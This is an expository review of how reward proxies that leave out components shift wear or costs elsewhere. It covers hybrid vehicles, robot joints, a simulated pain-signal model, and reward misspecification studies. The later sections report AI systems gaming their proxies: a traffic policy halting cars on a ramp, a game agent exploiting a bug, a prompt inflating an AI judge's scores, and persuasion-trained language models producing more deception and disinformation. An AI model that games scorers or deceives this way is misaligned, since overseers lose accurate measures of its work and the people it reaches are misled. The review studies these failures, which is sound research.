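Guo, Li and Outbib (2023), in *A Lifetime Extended Energy Management Strategy for Fuel Cell Hybrid Electric Vehicles*, trained a controller for a simulated car based on the Toyota Mirai. Apart from losses in the electronics, their model has

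battery power = power demanded − fuel-cell power

so the two sources share a fixed total, like the batteries in Srinivasa and colleagues' fleet. Suppose the demand alternates every minute between 10 and 50 kilowatts. If the fuel cell follows it, the battery does nothing. If the fuel cell stays at 30 kilowatts, the battery has to absorb 20 kilowatts for one minute and deliver 20 the next. The battery in this car holds only about 1.6 kilowatt-hours, so each swing moves about a fifth of its capacity, at a rate that would empty it in five minutes.

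The reward subtracts three things: the hydrogen used, a penalty on the battery's state of charge, and a penalty on each fuel-cell start. The charge penalty is

k · (SOC − SOC_ref)²

where SOC is the state of charge and SOC_ref is the level the designers want to keep. (The paper prints the start term with a plus sign, which would reward starts, but the text describes it as a penalty.) The reward has no term for battery wear.

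The charge penalty keeps the battery from running flat, but it is a poor substitute for a wear penalty. If power swings of a given size become ten times as fast, the charge moves a tenth as far and the penalty falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, but the same amount of energy passes through the battery every hour. Fast swings are also the ones a designer most wants to keep away from the fuel cell.

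Guo and colleagues trained one controller with the start penalty and one without it. On a standard American city driving cycle, the penalty clearly reduced the number of starts. Both controllers began with the battery at 50% and finished at about 48% or 49%. The final charge is a very poor measure of battery wear, because a battery can charge and discharge many times and still return to the same level. Comparing the two controllers could have shown whether the penalty shifted load onto the battery, but the paper doesn't report the battery's wear or the total energy that passed through it.

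The reward also leaves out three of the four kinds of fuel-cell wear. A controller can avoid a start by letting the cell idle at low power, but idling also wears the cell. The 2022 postal-vehicle study puts the wear from one on-off cycle at 0.00196%, or about 14 microvolts for a cell running at 0.7 volts. Skvor (2021), in *Health Aware Optimisation of the Energy Management*, uses a rate of 8.7 microvolts per hour at low load. At these rates, one on-off cycle does as much damage as 1.6 hours of idling, so idling through a shorter stop wears the cell less than switching it off and on, although it uses hydrogen.

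Newer rewards cover more of the fuel cell's wear but don't always include the battery's. The reward in *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026) includes the cost of hydrogen, the cost of fuel-cell damage from load changes and high power, and a penalty on the battery's charge level, but it again omits battery wear. The controller chooses how fast the fuel cell's power should change, which makes smooth operation easier to learn.

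### Putting a price on battery wear

Chen and Larsson added the cost of fuel-cell and battery wear to a controller for Volvo's hybrid vehicles. At each moment the controller, which is not learned, converts battery electricity into an equivalent amount of hydrogen and chooses the power split with the lowest total cost, including wear. In simulation, fuel-cell wear fell significantly, while battery wear and fuel consumption rose by amounts Chen and Larsson consider acceptable.

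This is the clearest sign of the trade-off in a vehicle, and it appeared even though the controller's objective included battery wear. It doesn't count as load displacement, because the battery was a measured component. But without a battery term, nothing in the objective would have kept the increase to an acceptable level.

The trade can be worthwhile if the fuel cell is much more expensive. Skvor uses prices of €13,487 for the fuel cell and €1,848 for the battery, from a table in which most values are approximate substitutes for confidential ones. At those prices, 1% of the fuel cell's life is worth about 7% of the battery's. Skvor compared controllers for a heavy truck on one 90-kilometre route, including one that minimised only hydrogen use and one that also counted wear in both parts. She concludes that counting wear lowers the total cost of owning the truck and works better than simple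 limits on how the fuel cell may run. Her wear models assume a constant battery temperature and ignore ageing from time alone.

Ghaderi, Kandidayeni and colleagues (2020) found in *Investigation of the battery degradation impact on the energy management* that an ageing battery considerably affects a hybrid's total cost. Some learned controllers account for battery wear. *Learning-Based Energy Management Strategy of Fuel Cell City Buses*, for example, models wear in both the battery and the fuel cell.

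Better control can also reduce wear in the battery and the fuel cell at once. Chen and Larsson describe a predictive controller by Jia and colleagues that used less hydrogen and caused less wear in both than a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The power balance fixes how much the two sources must supply together at each moment, but their total damage can vary.

A direct test of whether load shifts would train the same controller with and without a battery-wear term and report the wear on both parts. Without such a test, we know from the power balance that the battery must take over the swings in power, but not how much sooner it wears out.

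### What a torque penalty leaves free

Designers often train robots with a penalty on total joint torque, the twisting force that the motors apply, or on energy use. Either penalty can let the controller overload one joint. Suppose four identical joints can do a task with torques of 6, 0, 0 and 0, or with 3, 3, 3 and 3. The squared torques add up to 36 in both cases, so a penalty on their sum is the same. With a fatigue exponent of m = 4, the joint under a torque of 6 wears 16 times as fast as each joint under a torque of 3, and the total damage is four times as high as when the joints share the load equally.

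An energy penalty can also miss loads that are held still. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by speed, so a robot that holds a heavy box motionless does no mechanical work, although its gears carry the load. Even perfect measurements of motor torque miss some loads. A robot standing with a straight leg needs hardly any torque at the knee, because its weight passes through the joint, but the knee bearing still carries that weight. A torque penalty therefore favours straight legs whether or not they are good for the bearings.

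Robots with several arms, legs or fingers can also load their own parts without affecting the task. When two arms squeeze a box from opposite sides with equal force, the forces cancel and the box stays where it is. *A Generalized Theory of Load Distribution in Redundantly-actuated Robotic Systems* (2026) calls such forces internal loads and notes that they can cause friction and wear. A reward based only on the box's position would not penalise squeezing it harder than necessary. However, because different combinations of forces can achieve the same task, a controller can also choose one that spreads the load more evenly.

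One alternative is to penalise the highest torque instead of the total, as *Design of Extra Robotic Legs for Augmenting Human Payload Capabilities* (2020) does for robotic legs that help a person carry heavy equipment. In some postures, several combinations of motor torques can support the same load, and the design uses the one with the lowest maximum. In the four-joint example, this would give torques of 3, 3, 3 and 3. This method still leaves out the bearings, and it treats a torque that occurs once the same as one that occurs a million times.

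The examples show only that the penalties would allow a trained robot to wear out one joint to spare the others, not that one has done so.

### Balancing wear between six joints

Li, Zeng and Li (2026), in *RUL-Aware RRT*, tried to even out the wear in a simulated six-joint industrial arm, which has to stop when any one joint fails. Their method is a planner, not a learned policy. An ordinary planner of this type builds a branching set of possible movements and keeps the shortest route to the goal. Theirs uses the cost

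Σ |Δqⱼ| + Σ γⱼ |Δqⱼ| / RULⱼ

where Δqⱼ is how far joint j turns and RULⱼ is its remaining useful life, which starts at 1,000. The weights γⱼ average one and are higher for more worn joints. After each task, the program reduces each joint's remaining life according to how far the joint turned.

All six joints started with equal remaining life, and the robot performed 80 pick-and-place tasks. At the end, remaining life ranged from about 704 to 835 with the ordinary planner and from about 730 to 790 with the wear-aware planner, so the healthier joints took on more of the movement. The most worn joint had 4.1% more life left than under the ordinary planner. Li and colleagues also tested two other wear curves, which gave gains of 1.7% and 0.5%.

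The wear term can hardly explain these gains, at least with the formula as printed. When every joint has a remaining life of 1,000, the wear term adds only a thousandth to the cost of a movement. Even with remaining lives of 704 and 835, the cost of turning the more worn joint is only about 0.05% higher than that of turning the other. The new planner also measures distance by adding up the joint movements instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which may have had a larger effect.

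The pattern of gains also suggests that they were partly due to chance. If the joints had made the same movements under all three wear curves, the 4.1% gain would have grown to about 5% and 8% under the other two. Instead it shrank, so the planner must have saved less movement in those runs.

The planner also had little movement to redistribute. Each task fixes the joint angles at the start and the end, so every joint has to turn at least the difference between them. The planner can choose only which joints turn further than that.

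The study still shows how an objective that ignores wear can leave joints unevenly worn, even when they start out equal. But it measures wear only by how far each joint turns, so a degree of movement under a heavy load counts the same as a degree with no load. A planner could therefore balance this score across the joints while making the real fatigue less even.

### Work that hurts only while you do it

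A device that relieves one human joint may change how its wearer moves and so put more load on another. A powered knee brace, for instance, might alter the wearer's stride and increase the load on the hip. Testing this directly would require measuring the load on both joints with and without the brace.

*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) studies a related shift, from one kind of work to another, in a simulated body with one joint that wears. It is a single-author preprint with no experiments on people. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, which normally causes pain. Maass asks how much such a signal is worth to an agent that has only one body and can learn how fast that body wears only by wearing it down.

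The joint's condition, M, falls with use:

M_next = M − d/κ

Here d is the wear that the chosen work would cause in an average body. κ is this body's resistance to wear, which the agent never learns. Each year the agent divides its time between activities that differ in pay and in load, and the best-paid work is hard on the joint. If the agent's output falls below a minimum, the agent loses the job.

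The agent feels the cost of an activity only while doing it. It keeps an estimate of the pay, ŷⱼ, and of the felt cost, ĉⱼ, for each activity j, and then chooses the shares of time aⱼ that

maximise Σ aⱼŷⱼ, subject to Σ aⱼĉⱼ ≤ τ

where τ is the most felt cost it will accept. An activity it has not yet tried has an estimated cost of zero.

Maass proves that when this limit forces the agent to cut back, it switches to the untried activity with the highest reward, however harmful that activity really is. Untried activities use up none of the allowance, so the agent chooses between them by reward alone. In effect, untried work is a component that the agent does not measure.

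This example shows why memory matters. Suppose kneeling work pays 10 at a felt cost of 0.90, carpet laying pays 8 at 0.75, and light work pays 6 at 0.20. The limit is 0.38, as in Maass's floor-layer simulation. In the first year all three seem to have no cost, so the agent does only kneeling work. In the second year it cuts kneeling to 42% of its time and spends the rest laying carpet, which still seems to have no cost. The table shows the true cost each year for agents with different memories, ignoring noise and the effects of accumulated wear.

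| Year | Remembers everything | Remembers only last year | Remembers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With full memory, the agent tries each activity once and then settles on a mix that actually meets the limit, mostly light work with some kneeling. With one year's memory, it has no record of carpet laying after a year of light work, so it goes back to laying carpet every second year. With no memory, no activity appears to count towards the limit when the agent chooses, so the limit never has any effect. Maass also proves this last result for any signal that the agent receives only after it has chosen its work.

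### Two thousand simulated knees

Maass simulated 2,000 floor layers from age 16 to at most 65, with eight kinds of working day and rates of cartilage loss based on published measurements. Maass ran each simulated worker's career several times under different rules, so the comparisons are between identical bodies.

| Rule | Average age at which the work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, feels nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 |
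| Feels, remembers only the last period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels and remembers | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Feeling and memory together added 4.4 years to working life, and about three-quarters or more of that came from memory. Agents that remembered only the last period went back to heavy work 6.6 times in an average career, while those with full memory never did. Working life became longer for 69.3% of the bodies and shorter for none, but output fell for 23.1% of them.

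The table also shows that a worker who knew from the start which tasks were gentle would last longer without feeling anything. Maass excludes this rule as a baseline because a new floor layer wouldn't know this. A designer with data from many machines might well know it, and the signal would then help much less. When Maass trained agents by reinforcement learning across many simulated bodies, the signal added only 0.65 years and reduced output slightly.

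Memory's benefit was also less clear in these trained agents. Removing the memory made no clear difference to how many agents lost their jobs. In a stricter test, removing every input that carried past signals slightly lengthened the average working life, from 46.28 to 46.90 years. Maass suspects that the agents learned more easily with fewer inputs, but the result still went against the prediction.

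A rule limiting how much any worker may kneel reverses the main result. Under that rule, feeling and memory shortened the average working life by 1.02 years, and 43.6% of the bodies lost time. Maass argues that the limit gives workers who feel nothing the same protection that pain would have given them. In the simulation, the agent with memory also spends about half of the working day on knee-loading work, compared with a measured 41% for real floor layers.

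### Why memory was a cost for the care robot

Maass's simulated care robot lifts patients until it loses its safety certification. The simulation calculates joint wear by applying Miner's rule to loads from a physics simulator. The robot kept its certification for an average of 51.5 months without a load signal and 323.3 months with a signal of the present load. Adding memory reduced the average to 289.2 months.

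The robot doesn't need to remember how hard an activity is on its motors, because it can calculate this for every activity, including those it hasn't tried, from the signals at its motors and a table of how much each activity loads each motor. With the signals alone, the robot raised the share of time spent on its gentlest activity from 5% to 24%. Adding memory raised this to 44% and lowered the average load further, but Maass considers this overprotective because it shortened the robot's certified service.

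The floor layer learns how harmful a task is only by doing it, so it moves from one harmful task to the next. The robot, by contrast, can go straight to the gentlest task because its load table covers every task in advance. The model includes only one of the floor layer's joints, the knee, so its results cannot show whether sparing the knee would overload a hip or the back.

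## Does stronger optimisation make the shift worse?

Stronger optimisation of an incomplete proxy often makes the shift worse. The true reward sometimes falls abruptly, but in many experiments it keeps rising. The clearest evidence comes from simulations of traffic, games and businesses, where researchers know the true objective and can measure the loss. None of them involves fatigue. "Stronger" can mean a larger network, longer training, finer control or a choice among more candidates, and these don't all have the same effect.

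### Nine faulty proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true objective. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

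They sort the faults into three kinds. A proxy can give the right things the wrong weights, measure the wrong concept, or have too narrow a scope, measuring the right thing in only some places or at some times.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Misaligned? | Abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
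| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises illness too little | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
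| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, meaning that the true reward dropped. In four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Wrong weights led to misalignment in one case out of four, and the other two kinds of fault together did so in four out of five. Pan and colleagues chose the proxies by hand, so these figures don't show how often proxies fail in practice.

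Two of the "wrong concept" proxies leave out something the true reward includes, much as a blade reward leaves out the pitch drives. In the epidemic example, the proxy includes infections and the severity of the restrictions, while the true reward also includes political cost. The larger network imposed strict rules earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But people had to live under strict rules when few of them seemed to be ill, which the true reward penalises as a political cost.

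In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more of the drug. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. This result counts as a failure only because the true objective here is the patient's expected cost, and a doctor who cared only about health would call it a success.

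Other ways of strengthening the optimisation also lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table lists this proxy as harmless. In the traffic task, Pan and colleagues rounded the network's chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy score stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the epidemic task, giving the network better information through more infection testing had a similar but smaller effect, and in both tasks a designer watching only the proxy score would not have noticed the harm.

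Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, which they calculated over 30 runs of each policy they checked. The correlation was lower for fully trained policies than for policies early in training, so a check early in training makes a proxy look safer than it is.

### Holding a car on the ramp

In the best-documented traffic case, cars join a highway from a ramp. The network sets the acceleration of a few of the cars, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. Simulated human drivers go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front. The true objective is short commutes with gentle acceleration, but the proxy uses average speed instead of commuting time.

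Smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, so the highway traffic did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

A made-up example shows how average speed and average commute time can both rise. Suppose that merging slows 20 cars from 30 to 27 metres per second. If one car waits on the ramp instead, the other 19 drive at 30 and the average speed rises to 28.5. Over three kilometres, each of the 19 saves 11 seconds. If the waiting car takes ten minutes to get through, the average commute rises from 111 to 125 seconds. This can happen because one stopped car lowers the average speed by at most a twentieth, however long it waits, while every extra second of waiting adds to the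 average commute.

This proxy moves delay from many cars to a few, but the stopped car is still part of the average, so the proxy includes the delay but gives it the wrong weight. The proxy that measures speed only near the merge is closer to load displacement, because it doesn't penalise queues anywhere else. Pan and colleagues compare it to a city that monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. One of them labelled 9 of 16 policies trained on this proxy as problematic, judging by their true rewards and leaving out ambiguous cases. The paper doesn't describe how those policies drove, so it establishes that the true reward fell but not that congestion moved outside the measured area.

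The abruptness is itself a problem. A large network that stops on the ramp is behaving in a different way from the small network, not just a more extreme one, so tests on small networks would give no reason to expect it. Pan and colleagues therefore also propose detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains it geometrically. The paper starts from the geometry behind Skalse and colleagues' theorem, in which every policy is a point and every reward rises at a constant rate in one direction across those points. The set of possible policies has flat sides and corners because no controller can visit states in arbitrary proportions.

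Training moves the policy roughly in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. Away from the boundary of the feasible region, this also raises the true reward, as long as the directions in which the two rewards rise fastest are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches the boundary, training continues along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and moving that way may reduce the true reward.

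The same thing can happen with only two numbers. Let x be the relief for a measured part and y the relief for an omitted one. The proxy is x and the true reward is x + y, so the angle between them is 45 degrees. The machine's limits are

2x + y ≤ 4 and y ≥ −2

| Stage | Proxy, x | Omitted relief, y | True reward, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First limit reached | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| End of training | 3 | −2 | 1 |

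At first, the controller relieves the measured part without adding load to the other. Once it reaches the first limit, each further unit of relief adds two units of load to the omitted part. The proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward loses half of what it had gained. On a real machine, the trade-off may worsen gradually instead of abruptly, as it did in Hummel and colleagues' tests of pitch control.

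Karwowski and colleagues prove that along the steepest path, the proxy reward rises less and less for each unit of distance the policy moves. At each new wall, the path may also turn in a direction that lowers the true reward, so a fall becomes more likely later in training.

The experiments used small artificial environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with random transitions. The true rewards were random, and each proxy mixed the true reward with a second random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised more strongly. The falls were less severe when the agent was trained mainly for immediate rewards. The 19.3% includes falls of any size and comes from random rewards, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that a turbine controller will go wrong.

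### What stopping early costs

If the trouble starts at a wall, a designer could stop training there. Karwowski and colleagues prove that it is safe to continue until

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ · ‖R‖

Distance is the change in the policy's visit counts, and ‖R‖ is the size of the proxy reward, ignoring any part of it that no policy can affect. The designer has to supply θ, an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

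In the two-part example, θ is 45 degrees and ‖R‖ is 1, so the threshold is 0.71. On the first stretch, the proxy gains 1 for each unit of distance. On the second, it gains 1 over a distance of √5, or 0.45 per unit. The rule stops training at the first limit, where the true reward is highest.

The rule ignores which way the limit slopes because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle θ. Suppose the limits were 2x − y ≤ 4 and y ≤ 2. After reaching the first limit, each further unit of relief for the measured part would bring two units for the omitted one. The true reward would climb from 2 to 5, but the rule would still stop at 2.

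In the experiments, early stopping prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method where avoiding a fall is essential. They also derive a training objective that maximises the worst case over all true rewards within the angle θ.

Bounding θ is the hard part of applying the rule to a machine. If the real angle is larger than the designer assumed, the rule may give no more protection than having no rule. A designer can estimate the angle with a resource-intensive measurement of the true objective, such as a detailed simulation with a rainflow count for every important part. But if the proxy omits a part because nobody has modelled it, the designer has no basis for choosing θ.

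### The same curve in language models

Developers often train language models on the score of a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true score. It then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate the large one and used them as proxies.

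They optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the true score rose and later fell, following the curves

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from its original ones. α describes the early gain and β the later loss. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it returns to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. Sampling sixty times as many answers raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so best-of-n needs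 a very large number of answers to reach a large d.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a better proxy could withstand more optimisation. The size of the model being trained hardly mattered. The true score peaked at almost the same distance for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and true score was about the same. This conflicts with Pan and colleagues' results, although it rests on only two sizes. Gao and colleagues' larger model gave better answers from the start and had less to gain. At the least, network size is not a reliable measure of how strongly training optimises a proxy.

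Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in the true score, so the true score never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in their experiment mainly to unusual answers, for which the proxy is no longer accurate. They compare this to a proxy that omits relevant features, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The comparison is an interpretation, since the experiment did not identify a particular quality that got worse.

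### Real costs and fooled scorers

A rising score can hide two problems. In displacement, a real cost goes up somewhere the score doesn't measure. In exploitation, the system satisfies a faulty scorer and the work gets no better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a clear case of exploitation. A revised prompt copied an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists four targets of exploitation: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator itself, and the tools or tests around it.

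Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) report the closest language-model parallel to load displacement in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. In their simulation, a language model buys produce for a wholesaler over 90 days, and success is measured by the change in the value of the business. In early experiments, they trained Qwen3.8-27B on a daily score for restocking single items, which raised that score but lowered the 90-day value. All the items share trucks, storage and cash, so an order that looks good for one item can use up what the others need.

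A later version of the training, which taught the model to keep its commitments to protect customers from missed deliveries, shifted a cost in a subtler way. On an unfamiliar business, the model reversed those commitments 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. But the model had not changed its stocking habits early in the quarter, so it kept its commitments by relying on emergency supplies, which cost about two and a half times the wholesale price, and on a supplier that was getting worse. Average profit rose by $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the benefit could easily be zero.

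A reward that counts only correct answers can also make a model more overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Its accuracy improved, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of how far confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The improvement in accuracy was real and did not come from exploiting errors in the scoring. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct answer, and it gives no credit for uncertainty.

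Ma and colleagues prove that the update that most improves an overconfident model's accuracy worsens its calibration if confidence and correctness are positively correlated. They improved calibration without losing accuracy by rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports success with a single reward for both, although that method lost accuracy in Ma and colleagues' tests. The conflict comes from training accuracy and calibration through the same update, and a designer can avoid at least part of it.

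Harm can also fall on people outside the system, much as one turbine's wake loads the next turbine. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%, and social media engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. These are relative increases, so the largest may start from a low base. The models behaved this way even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

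### Better scores for code

Evidence about computer code is less consistent, partly because few researchers look for side effects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 measured any such quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve.

Kadam then tested ten techniques under equal computing budgets. One repeatedly sends code back to the model with an automatic analyser's complaints. It was among the few that produced code with fewer complaints than best-of-n sampling, but an AI judge rated its code lower on every model. It also lowered correctness on a standard test set by up to 9.94 percentage points on the two models that were best at the start. With best-of-n sampling, choosing from more samples also reduced the share of programs that passed hidden tests on both Gemma models.

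Those losses may not occur on new problems. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, none of the techniques clearly changed correctness. Kadam suspects that much of the loss is specific to the older test set, which the models had probably seen in training. Best-of-n sampling also did well on several qualities that its ranking did not include. It matched or beat prompting, planning, self-correction, a reviewing agent and retrieval in at least 13 of 16 comparisons with each.

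Training seems to neglect code efficiency rather than reduce it. *RLPF* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning for code mostly rewards correctness and leaves efficiency to be checked afterwards. Among the 13 current models in Kadam's study, the more capable ones wrote more secure and more maintainable code, but not more efficient code. If efficiency stays level while other qualities improve, the load has not shifted onto it.

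Computing cost can be necessary for success or wasted. Coding agents designed mainly to complete tasks use many tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) reports that making a model reason less saves tokens but lowers its success rate. However, an outside controller that learns from earlier tasks cut the average cost by 18.4% to 30.9%, and success rose in four of five settings, so at least that part of the cost was not needed for success.

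### When more optimisation is harmless

More optimisation does no harm if the proxy ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward. In Wahi's example, the proxy is always too high by a constant, so its scores are wrong but the best policy still scores highest. Independent noise of the kind Gao and colleagues analyse is nearly as safe, since it wastes some of the optimisation effort without turning gains into losses.

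An omitted quality may also improve along with the measured one. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the game Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and earned points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, and earned a high proxy score without flying.

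Optimisation is also safe while it only removes waste, but neither the early trend in results nor the distance a policy has moved reliably shows when the waste is gone. Wahi describes earlier work on best-of-n sampling in which the true reward could improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Distance is unreliable because a policy can move a long way in directions where the proxy is accurate, or move only a short way and reach a fault near where it started.

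## How can a reward be designed to protect the components it might omit?

A designer can protect a component by adding its damage to the reward, but only if they know that the controller affects the component and can estimate the damage. If nobody can measure or model the component, the designer has to restrict the controller's behaviour instead, for example by limiting how far it can move the actuators or by keeping it close to a controller with a good record. These restrictions reduce performance somewhat, and each still leaves some ways to shift load.

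### Tracing the forces

Every actuator pushes against something, and the part it pushes has to pass the force on. A designer can follow the force from part to part until it reaches the ground, listing each part along the way and each way it could fail. For a wind turbine, the list might begin like this:

| Actuator | Parts it affects | Ways they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch drives | Drive gears, blade bearings, blades, rotor shaft, tower | Surface wear and rolling fatigue in the bearings, blade bending in and out of the rotor plane, tower sway |
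| Generator | Gearbox, rotor shaft, tower | Fatigue of gear teeth, twisting of the shaft, sideways sway |
| Yaw drives | Yaw gears and bearing, blades, blades of the next turbine | Bearing wear, blade bending |

The last column is included because reducing one kind of damage to a part can increase another. In Stammler and colleagues' blade bearing, individual pitch control (IPC) seemed to reduce surface wear but increase the risk of rolling fatigue, and a single "bearing" term could hide that trade-off. Some effects also reach parts without passing through the structure. For example, a turned rotor can move its wake onto a neighbouring turbine, and a battery can age after the run has ended.

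The designer can check the list in a detailed simulation by moving one actuator at a time and recording how much each load changes. The test should cover a range of frequencies, because a tower may hardly respond to slow pitching but sway strongly when the pitching matches its natural frequency. The reward can leave out a part whose load stays about the same whatever the actuators do, because its damage is about the same under every policy. But a simulation shows loads only on the parts it models. Schena and colleagues' turbine had no moving tower, so testing it could not have added tower sway to the list.

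### The total damage or the worst part?

The designer then has to combine the damage estimates into one number. Let Dᵢ be the share of part i's life that a controller uses up in a year. Three possible scores, all of which the controller should minimise, are

repair cost = Σ cᵢDᵢ

worst part = max Dᵢ

p-norm = (Σ Dᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here cᵢ is the cost of replacing part i, including lost production. The p-norm is a plain sum when p = 1 and approaches the damage to the worst part as p grows.

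Suppose a machine has three parts that cost the same to replace, and the designer can choose between three controllers:

| Controller | Damage per year to A, B and C | Sum | p-norm, p = 2 | Worst part | Years to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1%, 1%, 10% | 12% | 10.1% | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 3%, 3%, 7% | 13% | 8.2% | 7% | 14.3 |
| 3 | 6%, 6%, 6% | 18% | 10.4% | 6% | 16.7 |

The sum selects controller 1, which is the right choice if mechanics can replace each part as it wears out. If the first failure ends the machine's service life, controller 3 is best, and the worst-part rule selects it. The p-norm selects controller 2 for any p between about 1.2 and 7.

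The controller with the lowest repair cost can change with component prices. It is controller 2 if C costs three times as much as A or B, and controller 3 if C costs ten times as much.

A mistake about a single part can make the worst-part rule select the wrong controller. Suppose the fatigue model estimates twice the real damage to C. The rule would still select controller 3, which would last 16.7 years, while controller 1 would last 20 years and controller 2 would last 28.6. This is one reason to prefer a moderate p when the damage estimates are uncertain, even for a machine that stops at the first failure.

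A moderate p also makes learning easier. Under the worst-part rule, reducing damage to A or B does not improve the score as long as C is the most damaged part. With p = 2, a small reduction in damage to any part improves the score. Under controller 2, such a reduction counts 7/3 times as much for C as for A.

The designer must compare the parts' damage over their whole lives, not step by step. Suppose each step does one unit of damage to a single part. If the damage alternates between A and B for ten steps, each part ends with 5 units, but if A takes all of it, A ends with 10. A penalty on the worst damage in each step adds up to 10 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. To do so, the designer can keep each part's running total in the state and penalise the increase in the norm of these totals at every step. Without discounting, these penalties add up to the final norm, just as the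 per-step damage formulas add up to the total damage.

### A reward for tool life

Wu and colleagues apply the worst-part rule within a single tool held by a robot. Their program uses finite element analysis to calculate the stress in every small element of the tool from its shape, its material and the forces on it, so the designer does not have to guess where it will break.

Tool life is known only at the end of an episode, so the program spreads the life reward back over the earlier steps:

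reward at step t = task reward + g^(T−t) · (η − η_low)/(η_high − η_low)

Here η is the estimated number of repetitions the tool has left, and T is the last step. In the main task, episodes have 20 steps and g is 0.95, so the last step receives the whole life reward and the first receives a little over a third of it.

Spreading the reward gives early movements some feedback, but it does not identify the movement that did the damage, because every step in an episode receives the same life score apart from the factor g. It also changes the balance between the two goals, because the life reward counts about 13 times over a full episode instead of once.

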